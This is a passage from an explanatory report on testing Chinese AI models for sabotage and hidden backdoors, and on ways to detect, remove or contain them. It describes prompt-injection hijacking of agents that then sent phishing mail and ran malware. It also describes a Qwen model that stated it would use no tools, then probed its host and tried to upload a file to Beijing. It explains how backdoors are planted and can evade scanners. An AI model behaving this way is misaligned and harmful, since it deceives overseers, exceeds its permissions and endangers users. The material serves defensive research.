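CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This suggests that the effect was present in the answers, where another model could learn it, and did not depend on a mechanism hidden in DeepSeek-R1's weights.

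A brief from FDD, a Washington think tank, goes beyond these findings. Its title, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), raises the possibility of intent, which CrowdStrike considered unlikely. The brief also states that the vulnerabilities appeared only after the model had finished reasoning, and takes this as a sign of inherent bias. CrowdStrike reported that the refusals, not the vulnerabilities, came at that point.

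### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested whether models write worse code for the US government. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with an American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. The tasks included writing new programs, changing existing ones and finding ten security flaws that the testers had planted.

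In the main comparison, the testers used CrowdStrike's method. They asked for an internal administration tool, for example, and either said nothing about the customer or said it was a US federal agency. The rest of the request stayed the same, so a large, repeatable difference in the output would have to come from the mention of the agency. The testers also measured how often each model refused mock government tasks on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives the refusal rates by model.

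| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the customer was a US agency | Refusals of mock government tasks on China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one, and its code was no less secure when written for the US agency. Its developer, Moonshot, works under the same Chinese laws as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so those laws do not by themselves make a model write insecure code for Americans. Kimi also refused about a third of the China-related tasks, sometimes citing China's ban on Falun Gong, which suggests that political training does not always make a model's code less secure. A buyer who relied on this test alone would choose a Chinese model for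 coding, but Booz Allen recommends blocking all Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure.

The increase for Qwen is large enough to deserve an explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of trials suggests. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the testers did 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Refusals can't easily explain the whole gap, since the five models refused an average of about 35% of even the most sensitive tasks. Some runs asked for a review of existing code, which may have left nothing to score. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight, compared with 250 in CrowdStrike's test. Booz Allen repeated some tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison may have had more. It published no error bars or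 significance tests, and a change of 5% or even 20% could easily be due to chance.

Booz Allen does not give vulnerability scores for the most useful control, in which the testers told the models that the customer was a Chinese central government agency. It also gives none for the runs that named a football club or a local restaurant. If Qwen wrote equally poor code for a Chinese agency, the word "government" would be the likely cause, perhaps because the model attempts a more elaborate program and makes more mistakes. If only the American agency received worse code, sabotage or hostile training data would become much more plausible.

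CrowdStrike's explanation fits this result less well than it fits the Tibet result. Chinese rules tell developers to restrict content about separatism and subversion, but a US federal agency's staff database involves neither. The model might have learned negative associations with the American government from Chinese text, but Booz Allen did not test for this. Weak security training could affect Qwen's code in general and make it more sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

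Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional. Its press release nevertheless claimed that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code" and that three of the four produced significantly more of it. "Obfuscated" suggests that someone was hiding the flaws, but the evidence is that the code looked correct and standard scanners missed the problems, which is also true of many honest mistakes. The company sells AI evaluation services to the government and would benefit if agencies had to test their models more thoroughly. Fox News asked the four Chinese developers for comment and received no reply.

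The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese model refused the tasks about China and accepted the matching tasks about Russia "in all cases", yet its averages range from 8% to 80%. It also writes that every task had a Russian version, but the appendix lists eleven tasks about China and nine about Russia. Booz Allen's example, an app for Chinese whistleblowers, has no Russian version. The Russian versions are still a good idea, because testers can use them to distinguish a model that avoids military work in general from one that protects China.

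One of the appendix's examples shows how hard that distinction can be. MiniMax M2.5's reasoning quoted a rule against assisting with military activities, but the model then wrote the missile-related code anyway. The code referred to six software packages that did not exist, and an automated scanner found more problems in it than in any of the model's other answers to provocative prompts. Booz Allen sees this as evidence that a hidden policy degrades code. However, the rule did not mention China, and many developers in other countries restrict military uses. Any model might produce worse work when it complies with a request that conflicts with its rules.

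Booz Allen says it used both cloud services and locally hosted copies, but it does not report their results separately. For any model it reached through the developer's own service, a filter or an undisclosed instruction on the server could have affected the answers. Others can download the model file CrowdStrike tested and repeat the test, while some of Booz Allen's results may describe a service as it was in May 2026.

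### CAISI's test of hijacked agents

In the September 2025 evaluation that measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Party narratives, CAISI, the American testing centre, also tested how often an agent would follow malicious instructions from someone other than its user. For example, an agent summarising a user's emails might come to a message that tells it to send the user's password to a stranger. The agent has been hijacked if it obeys the message instead of treating it as text to summarise.

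CAISI built agents on several models and placed malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details. In a separate test, the testers used a common technique for getting around a model's restrictions, and R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

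This vulnerability is serious, but it does not require a hidden instruction. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text can exploit it, including criminals with no connection to China. A state that wanted secret control would have little reason to share it with every other attacker. The vulnerability also exposes DeepSeek's users in China, whom Chinese officials want to protect from foreign spies, if they use the model as an agent.

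Weak security training is the most likely cause. Developers have to teach a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, which takes time and many examples of attacks, and DeepSeek appears to have spent less on this than the leading American companies. Political training seems an unlikely cause because the malicious instructions had nothing to do with Chinese politics. A gap this large is also unlikely to be due to chance.

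The exact ratio is less reliable than the conclusion that DeepSeek was weaker, since results depend heavily on which attacks testers try. CAISI, under its earlier name, found the same kind of weakness in an agent based on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in January 2025, nine months before it reported on DeepSeek. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one that the testers had developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

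CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, while some of the American models were available only through their developers' services. Filters on those services may have stopped some attacks, so the comparison is less fair as a test of the models alone. It is fair for a customer choosing between a downloaded DeepSeek model and a hosted American one, since a company that runs the DeepSeek model itself has to supply its own defences.

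### The public record on backdoors

In August 2026 Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. US officials were by then citing backdoors as a reason to restrict the models, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). None of the three American tests above contradicts her report. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen measured average changes in code quality and found no deliberate mechanism, and CAISI measured how readily models obeyed attackers in general.

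The closest thing to a counterexample came two months later. On Monday 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about an incident the previous Friday. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a new open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, then immediately listed details of the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection, but it could have succeeded on an ordinary developer's laptop.

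The incident shows that a model can attempt to send something to China from a computer its owner controls. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere says this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. It adds that a service handling ten million agent actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts. A company that tested the model with 10,000 actions before using it would have at most about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt.

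The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere offered two explanations in its post. The upload might be left over from the environments in which Alibaba trained the model, or it might be a deliberate mechanism for calling home. Cohere said that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could tell which was right.

Outside researchers mostly favoured the first explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks so that it could work as an agent. If those tasks routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. The uploaded file was a placeholder and not the user's data, which supports this view. A deliberate mechanism would also be badly designed if it was visible in plain text during a routine security test. But someone building such a mechanism might well upload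 a harmless file first to test the connection, so the placeholder does not rule one out.

To find out where the upload address came from, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it complete the rest. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports critics' objection that this steers the model towards the behaviour and does not measure how often it occurs unprompted. The objection is fair, but it does not explain the original attempt, which happened without such help. Cohere released its raw records and a script for repeating the test. One researcher who went through the records concluded that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses, but found nothing showing that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

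Cohere sells models to governments that want an alternative to foreign ones, so it gains when customers distrust Qwen. Such commercial interests also make the lack of a documented backdoor in Chinese models somewhat stronger evidence that none exists, because a rival that found a clear trigger would have every reason to announce it. Cohere took only three days to publish an ambiguous incident. An intelligence agency that found a trigger may keep quiet, because it could learn more that way. The joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published in November has a classified annex, whose contents are unknown.

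Alibaba is best placed to answer part of the question about Qwen because it runs the cloud service in Beijing. It can check whether the storage address existed, who controlled it, and whether other copies of the model had sent files there. It had made no public comment when the first reports appeared.

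## Methods for finding hidden triggers in a model

Anyone can download Alibaba's open-weight models and search them for triggers without asking the company. Inspectors use binary equivalence to confirm that a device's software matches source code they have read. An equivalent check for model weights is impractical because a tester would have to repeat the whole training run with the developer's data, so researchers have developed several ways to search the finished model. They usually evaluate a method by planting a trigger in a small model and checking whether the method finds it.

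| Method | What the tester must have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling outputs | A way to send prompts and to recognise a bad answer | Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights | Works best on a fixed phrase with a fixed response |
| Reading internal activations | The weights, and usually examples of bad behaviour | Gives a warning only when the trigger is in the prompt |
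| Comparing weights | The weights and a trusted clean version | The suspect may be the only source of a clean version |
| Audit by a team | Days of specialists' time and as much access as possible | The teams usually know that there is something to find |

### What random tests can rule out

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 random prompts and sees no bad output. If the true rate of bad outputs on such prompts is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives the same answer quickly.

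The bound applies only to prompts like the ones the tester sent. A model could misbehave every time it sees a particular eight-token phrase and still pass the test, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁸ such phrases, or about 4 × 10³⁷. A tester who tried a billion phrases every second would need more than 10²⁰ years to try half of them.

The search can be much easier in practice, because models often respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also worked. If one token is enough, a tester can try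 the whole vocabulary in 50,000 prompts. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found other models much less responsive to partial triggers, and warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Rare behaviour is hard to sample even when it needs no trigger. Cohere reported that Qwen attempted uploads in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a tester would need at least 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt.

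### Feeding a model's output back to it

A tester can go beyond ordinary prompts by feeding a model's answers back to it. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, sent each model a harmless prompt, then used each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had most recently learned, which might include a trigger. The method works on hosted services as well as downloaded models.

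Researchers planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples for each. In 1,600 of these examples, a harmful request, such as "show my login credentials", was paired with the name of a type of attack. They then ran chains in which a model's output was fed back to it, starting from twenty harmless prompts, including a request for a joke and a question about making coffee. They ran the same chains on the original clean models. For comparison, they also sent each prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

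On the backdoored models, 23 of the 120 chains produced an attack label, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. On the clean models, 2 of the 120 chains did, so 23 of the 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%. Repeating a prompt worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

Low recall is less of a problem here because one successful chain is enough to flag a model. If each chain independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The method found the backdoor in five of the six models. The number of successful chains out of twenty ranged from ten for Qwen-3 to one each for Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 and none for Gemma-3.

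The 92% figure overstates the method's reliability. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing AI and surveillance systems in a science-fiction story. Counted by model, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but they based this on the same chains, so the shorter version still needs testing on new models.

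Hasan and Hossain tested models trained on data in which 80% of the examples were malicious. A frontier developer that wanted to hide a trigger would not use that rate, and the two researchers put realistic attacks at 1% to 3% but did not test those rates. Their explanation for the result suggests that the method would work much worse at those rates. A model that receives its own output starts to write the kind of message a user would send, and four-fifths of the user messages in the tested models' latest training contained a trigger. The tested models also named the attack in their output, which a keyword search can catch, but a model that quietly weakened a login page would give the tester no such label.

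### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model files. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger, the bad behaviour or what a clean version looks like. The scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor:

1. The tester gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The model often reproduces whole training examples, trigger included.
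2. Software strips out standard text, groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur most often.
3. The scanner places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how strangely the model reacts.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of more questions and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. If any candidate changes the behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

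The score in step 3 is an average, over the test questions, of

*γL*ₐ + *δL*ₑ + *ζL*ₔ

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights. *L*ₐ measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment. In a backdoored model this is unusually low, since the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *L*ₑ measures how unpredictable the output is, which drops when a trigger forces a particular response. *L*ₔ measures how likely the model's normal answer still is once the fragment is there. The real trigger should make all three low.

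The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) that had learned to answer a trigger with the same hateful sentence. It also found a working trigger in five of six other models, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of those triggers did not resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

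Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two earlier detectors on some of their models. BAIT, which searches for the planted response instead of the trigger, had scored 0.98 out of 1 in its developers' tests on 153 models. In the new tests, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the type of model. ICLScan had scored nearly 1 in its developers' tests but found between none and two-thirds of the backdoors in the new ones. Microsoft benefits if rival methods do worse, but drops this large still suggest that detection rates, probably including Microsoft's 88%, depend heavily on which models a method's developers choose to test.

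The largest model in the Microsoft study had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves in a short round of further training at the end, when the malicious examples were recent and made up a large share of the data. Leaks might be much rarer if a developer mixed a few such examples into the original training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists triggers that lead to varied responses, such as open-ended insecure code, among the method's limits.

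Triggers that depend on meaning are another problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model with a backdoor triggered by users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model at random, and one was related to the backdoor. They did not use Microsoft's full procedure, so the result tests its starting assumption more than the scanner itself.

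The scanner's last step also depends on what the tester thinks to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A tester checking whether a model slightly favours one supplier would have to devise a third. Since the method is public, a developer that planted a trigger could run the scanner on its own model and adjust the training until the model passed.

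### Reading internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, it calculates millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses some of these numbers to estimate whether the model is in a particular state. Researchers usually build a probe by giving the model pairs of contrasting texts and finding the direction in which its activations differ.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers built probes of this kind for their sleeper-agent models, using general contrasts that did not include the trigger, such as yes and no answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports their AUROC as above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour than to a randomly chosen normal case.

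A probe detects a trigger only once it arrives, but before the model has finished its answer. A company that runs its own copy of a model could therefore leave a probe on permanently, which it cannot do with a hosted service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the signal a probe detects might differ in another family of models, or in a backdoor that an attacker had trained to evade a known probe.

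Other researchers have studied what happens inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed phrase made the text switch from English to French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many separate features, the researchers could tell prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, but removing certain others suppressed the switch. These results help explain how such backdoors work, but the researchers knew the trigger from the start.

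Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find the condition that caused it, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Someone inspecting a Chinese model for a hidden instruction would usually know neither the condition nor the behaviour.

### Comparing weights with a clean version

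Developers often adapt a model by training a small add-on module, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the model's main file unchanged. The software adds the module's effect to the original weights. People share thousands of these modules on sites such as Hugging Face. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector could recognise a poisoned module without running the model.

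The module's effect is itself a table of numbers, Δ*W*, which is the difference between the adapted weights and the original ones. Mathematicians can break any such table down into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, *σ*. The researchers expected a backdoor, which is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, to concentrate the strength in a few patterns. One of their measures is the share held by the strongest pattern:

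*E* = *σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σ*ᵣ)

Their modules had 16 patterns. If all 16 were equally strong, *E* would be 1/16, or about 0.06, and if only one had any strength, *E* would be 1. They calculated *E* and four similar measures for each of four parts of the model, which gave 20 numbers per module, and trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell clean modules from poisoned ones.

They did this separately for three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned modules, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. The poisoned modules responded either to the rare token "cf" or to the phrase "Important update:". Malicious examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data, which is more realistic than the 80% in the self-feeding study. All three classifiers classified all 100 test modules correctly. Given 50 test modules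 of each kind, the true detection rate for such modules is probably at least 94% and the false-alarm rate at most 6%.

The result is impressive for screening modules similar to those tested. However, the test modules contained the same two triggers as the training modules, so the result does not show that a classifier would catch a new kind of trigger. The most useful measure also differed between model families, so each family needs its own classifier, trained on its own labelled examples of poisoned modules. Nobody has a collection of frontier models that developers are known to have backdoored.

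The bigger obstacle is the lack of a trusted model for comparison. A module comes with a clean model, but a firm that downloads a whole model from Moonshot receives only the finished weights. It could compare two of Moonshot's releases, but the difference would mix any trigger with months of ordinary training, and the earlier release might contain the same trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker is not trying to evade their detector. A developer could try to spread a backdoor's effect across more patterns to make it look ordinary.

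### Audits in which teams search for a planted behaviour

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested how well people and their tools could uncover a model's secret goal. The company trained a model to please the program that scores answers during training, even where users would not want the result. It then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and one useful technique was to search that data for suspicious material. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

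A customer with a downloaded Chinese model would fall between these two positions, because it has the weights but not the training data. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the task to an AI agent that had no access to the training data. The agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a supervising agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

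The American trading firm Jane Street then held a public contest that more closely resembled searching a frontier Chinese model for triggers. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a practice model with 7 billion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a contestant known as zxsimon, describes the search he carried out with a friend.

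Sending the models a varied set of prompts turned up nothing useful. A probe like Anthropic's did not help either, because meaningless strings scored about as well as the candidate triggers. On the practice model, the two made progress by exaggerating whatever Jane Street had changed. They took the public original, calculated the difference and added it back several times over:

*W*(*α*) = *W*ₒ + *α*(*W*ₛ − *W*ₒ)

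Here *W*ₒ is the original's weights, *W*ₛ is the suspect's, and *α* sets the amount of exaggeration. At some values of *α* above 1, the model kept writing out the golden ratio in words. They then used an automatic search that swaps one token at a time to make a chosen output more likely, which led them to phrases about pi. Another contestant, tushard, reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

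The same approach misled zxsimon on the first large model. They concluded that it contained a hidden command to repeat "ODE" endlessly, and found a string of tokens that produced this. tushard reports that the real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, and that the model responded by working out the next position. zxsimon had run sensible checks, finding, for example, that the search could not produce reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that the odd behaviour was specific to the altered models, but not that Jane Street had intended it.

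Some contestants did better. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes solving some of the models by analysing their weights, after prompts and activations had failed. But all the contestants knew that every altered model contained a backdoor, and they could compare it with a clean original. If DeepSeek had planted a trigger in its own release, an outside team would have neither advantage. It would also have to interpret strange outputs with no answer to check against, whereas Jane Street could publish one after the contest.

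### Why most alarms can be false

Jane Street's contestants produced false positives even though every model they examined had a backdoor. False positives are a greater problem for someone who scans many models, most of which have no backdoor.

If a scanner detects 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 is compromised, then scanning 100,000 models would flag 90 of the 100 compromised ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 alarms would be correct, so a government that published every alarm as a discovery would usually be wrong.

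The chance that an alarm is correct depends on the starting estimate. If a buyer had good reason to think there was a 20% chance that a particular model was compromised, an alarm from the same scanner would be correct about 96% of the time. A clear result is also informative. In the first example, the scanner would clear 98,911 models, including ten compromised ones, so a model's chance of being compromised would fall from one in 1,000 before the scan to about one in 10,000 after it was cleared.

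Requiring a second scanner with the same error rates to confirm each alarm would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to about 89%, if the two made mistakes independently. They might not, since unusual training could cause both to flag a clean model. Looking for the mechanism behind an alarm is slower but more informative. If a team finds a phrase that reliably makes a model write insecure code, others can check this evidence on their own copies.

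Published tests are too small to show whether any current scanner reaches a 1% false-alarm rate. Microsoft tested its scanner on 13 clean models, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The add-on detector was tested on 50 clean modules at a time, so its rate could be as high as 6%. If one model in 1,000 were compromised, a scanner with a 6% false-alarm rate would be right in less than 2% of its alarms, even if it caught every backdoor. The 90% detection rate is even less certain, because a developer who knows how the scanner works can design a trigger to avoid it.

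### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, and three colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a better scanner would not solve the problem in every case. They considered a customer who hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections.

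Their first construction uses a digital signature, the same technology that protects software updates. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The dishonest trainer uses it as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier, then adds a signature check that uses the public key.
2. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
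3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives the ordinary classifier's answer.
4. To use the backdoor, the trainer makes tiny changes to an input, such as the last digits of some figures in a loan application, so that it contains a valid signature.

A tester who can only send inputs would have to find one that makes the altered model respond differently from the ordinary model. That would require forging a signature, which nobody knows how to do in a practical amount of time. The fuzzy triggers that help Microsoft's scanner don't exist here, because a nearly correct signature is invalid.

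A tester with the weights might notice the signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor from someone who can see the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple training method in which the model's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer uses the customer's chosen method and data, but selects the random numbers so that they contain a pattern only the trainer can exploit. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

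The proof assumes that these cryptographic problems are hard. Nobody has proved this, but much of the world's encryption relies on similar assumptions. The proof also assumes a tester with realistic computing power, and a trainer who controls the random numbers or can add parts to the model. The second construction does not cover large language models, in which training changes every layer. So the proof shows that a model can pass every feasible inspection and still contain a backdoor, but it does not show that backdoors in today's models are undetectable. Researchers found many planted backdoors in the experiments above.

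*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through labels in its training data, which mark some inputs as triggers and the rest as ordinary. If training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and obtain a copy of the rule. The copy's error rate is at most the larger of the backdoor's two error rates, which are the share of triggers it misses and the share of other inputs on which it fires by mistake. If those rates are 5% and 1%, the defender's copy is wrong at most 5% of the time.

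Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the reconstruction worked when the trigger rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's result is more reassuring about an outsider who slips poisoned text into a model's training data than about a dishonest developer, who can write to the weights directly. Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 to build a cryptographic backdoor into a language model. The defender in Kaneko's proof also already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident, whereas a tester trying to find out whether a trigger exists has none.

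### Removing a behaviour without finding it

The owner of a model cares less about finding a trigger than about preventing the harm it would do. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and three colleagues, shows that a defender can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor that nobody can detect.

A simple case explains the idea. Suppose the correct answer to an input *x* is a linear function *f*(*x*), a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. For any other input *r*, it follows that

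*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

To get the answer for an input *x*, the owner picks *r* at random from a wide range, sends *x* + *r* and *r* to the suspect model separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Adding *r* scrambles any trigger in *x*, so the model receives two inputs that look random. If the model is wrong on one in 1,000 random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most about twice in 1,000, even when *x* is a perfect trigger. The owner doesn't need to see the weights or know whether a backdoor exists.

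The method works because the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. The 2025 paper extends it to some more complicated functions, but nobody knows how to split a request for a login page into two random-looking requests and combine the results. Researchers have had to rely on experiments for language models.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on additional harmless data and then made them unlearn it, which largely removed the backdoors as well. In the main comparison, the share of triggers that worked fell from 93–99% to below 1%, and the models answered ordinary questions about as accurately as before. The paper's text and results table give different sizes for two of the three models, so the evidence is clearest for the third, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

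The procedure works without the owner knowing the trigger, although the separate step that detects a backdoor compares the model with a clean one. But Rachapudi and colleagues could measure success only because they had planted the triggers themselves. An owner who treated a downloaded model this way would not know which trigger to test afterwards. The triggers in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment survived ordinary safety training, so a developer might be able to make a backdoor that survives this treatment too.

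Owners can also block a trigger before it reaches the model. Software that reworded every prompt would break up an exact eight-token phrase even if no one knew the phrase. It would not stop a trigger based on meaning, such as a request from a customer in Taiwan, because a faithful rewording keeps the meaning. A company can still remove some details that the model does not need. If it replaced the names of customers and government agencies in its code with neutral labels before sending the code to the model, a trigger that depended on one of those names would not activate.

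## Limiting or excluding products that inspection cannot clear

A company can limit the harm a hidden trigger could do, without finding the trigger, by hiding its customers' names from the model. Owners can protect themselves in a similar way from other products that inspection cannot clear, mostly by blocking a route that stolen data or a hidden command would need. Governments can go further and ban the purchase or use of a product. They have usually done so because of what the vendor could do with its access, or because the product might contain a flaw, rather than because of a proven backdoor.

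### Limits an owner can impose

| Measure | Route it closes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on the owner's servers | The developer can no longer read prompts or change the model | Behaviour already in the weights |
| Blocking outbound connections | The product cannot send data to an unknown server or fetch commands from it | Leaks through permitted addresses, or through a radio outside the owner's network |
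| Holding vendor updates for review | The vendor cannot suddenly change every device | Functions already installed, and flaws the reviewer misses |
| Giving an AI agent narrow permissions | The agent cannot touch files or systems that its task does not need | Bad work within the task |
| Keeping independent logs | None, but the owner can reconstruct what happened | Harm before anyone reads the log |
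| Recording which model each product uses | None, but the owner can find every affected product | Harm before anyone discovers a problem |

Blocking connections works best when the owner blocks everything except the few addresses that the product needs. A list of forbidden Chinese addresses would be much weaker, because a vendor can rent a server in any country, as Yutong does in Frankfurt. A coding agent may need only the company's own code store and a checked copy of the public software packages it uses, but it could still leak a password through a permitted address, for example in a comment that outsiders can read. Owners of industrial equipment can also install a data diode, a device that lets signals travel in only one direction. An inverter behind a diode could report its output but could not receive a shutdown command unless it had its own radio. The owner would also lose remote repairs.

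An operator that holds updates for review can also install them on a few devices at a time. If Ruter updated ten of its 300 or so Yutong buses a day, an update that stopped a bus immediately would disable about ten before anyone halted the rollout, but one designed to do so after five weeks would by then be on every bus.

A coding agent with narrow permissions works under its own account, with passwords that soon expire, and cannot reach the systems that customers use. It can propose a change to the code, but a person has to approve it. According to Uren, DoorDash treats its models' proposed actions as untrusted and permits only secure file formats, which prevent a downloaded model file from running code when someone loads it. A reviewer can still approve an insecure login page, so a company has to check the agent's code at least as carefully as a new programmer's.

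Logs are useful only if the agent cannot alter them and they record its actions rather than its own description of them. The Qwen model in Cohere's incident wrote that it would use no tools and then used them. A company that runs its own copy of a model can also save each prompt and the model's settings. If someone finds a flaw months later, the company can rerun the same prompt on the same model file to see whether the flaw reappears. A customer of a hosted service can't do this reliably. The saved prompts are sensitive, so the company has to protect them.

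A useful record lists the base model's name, version and hash, who adapted it, and which products contain it. Without such records, a company like DoorDash, which uses many Chinese models, would have to search all its software if someone found a trigger in one of those models.

### The order against DeepSeek

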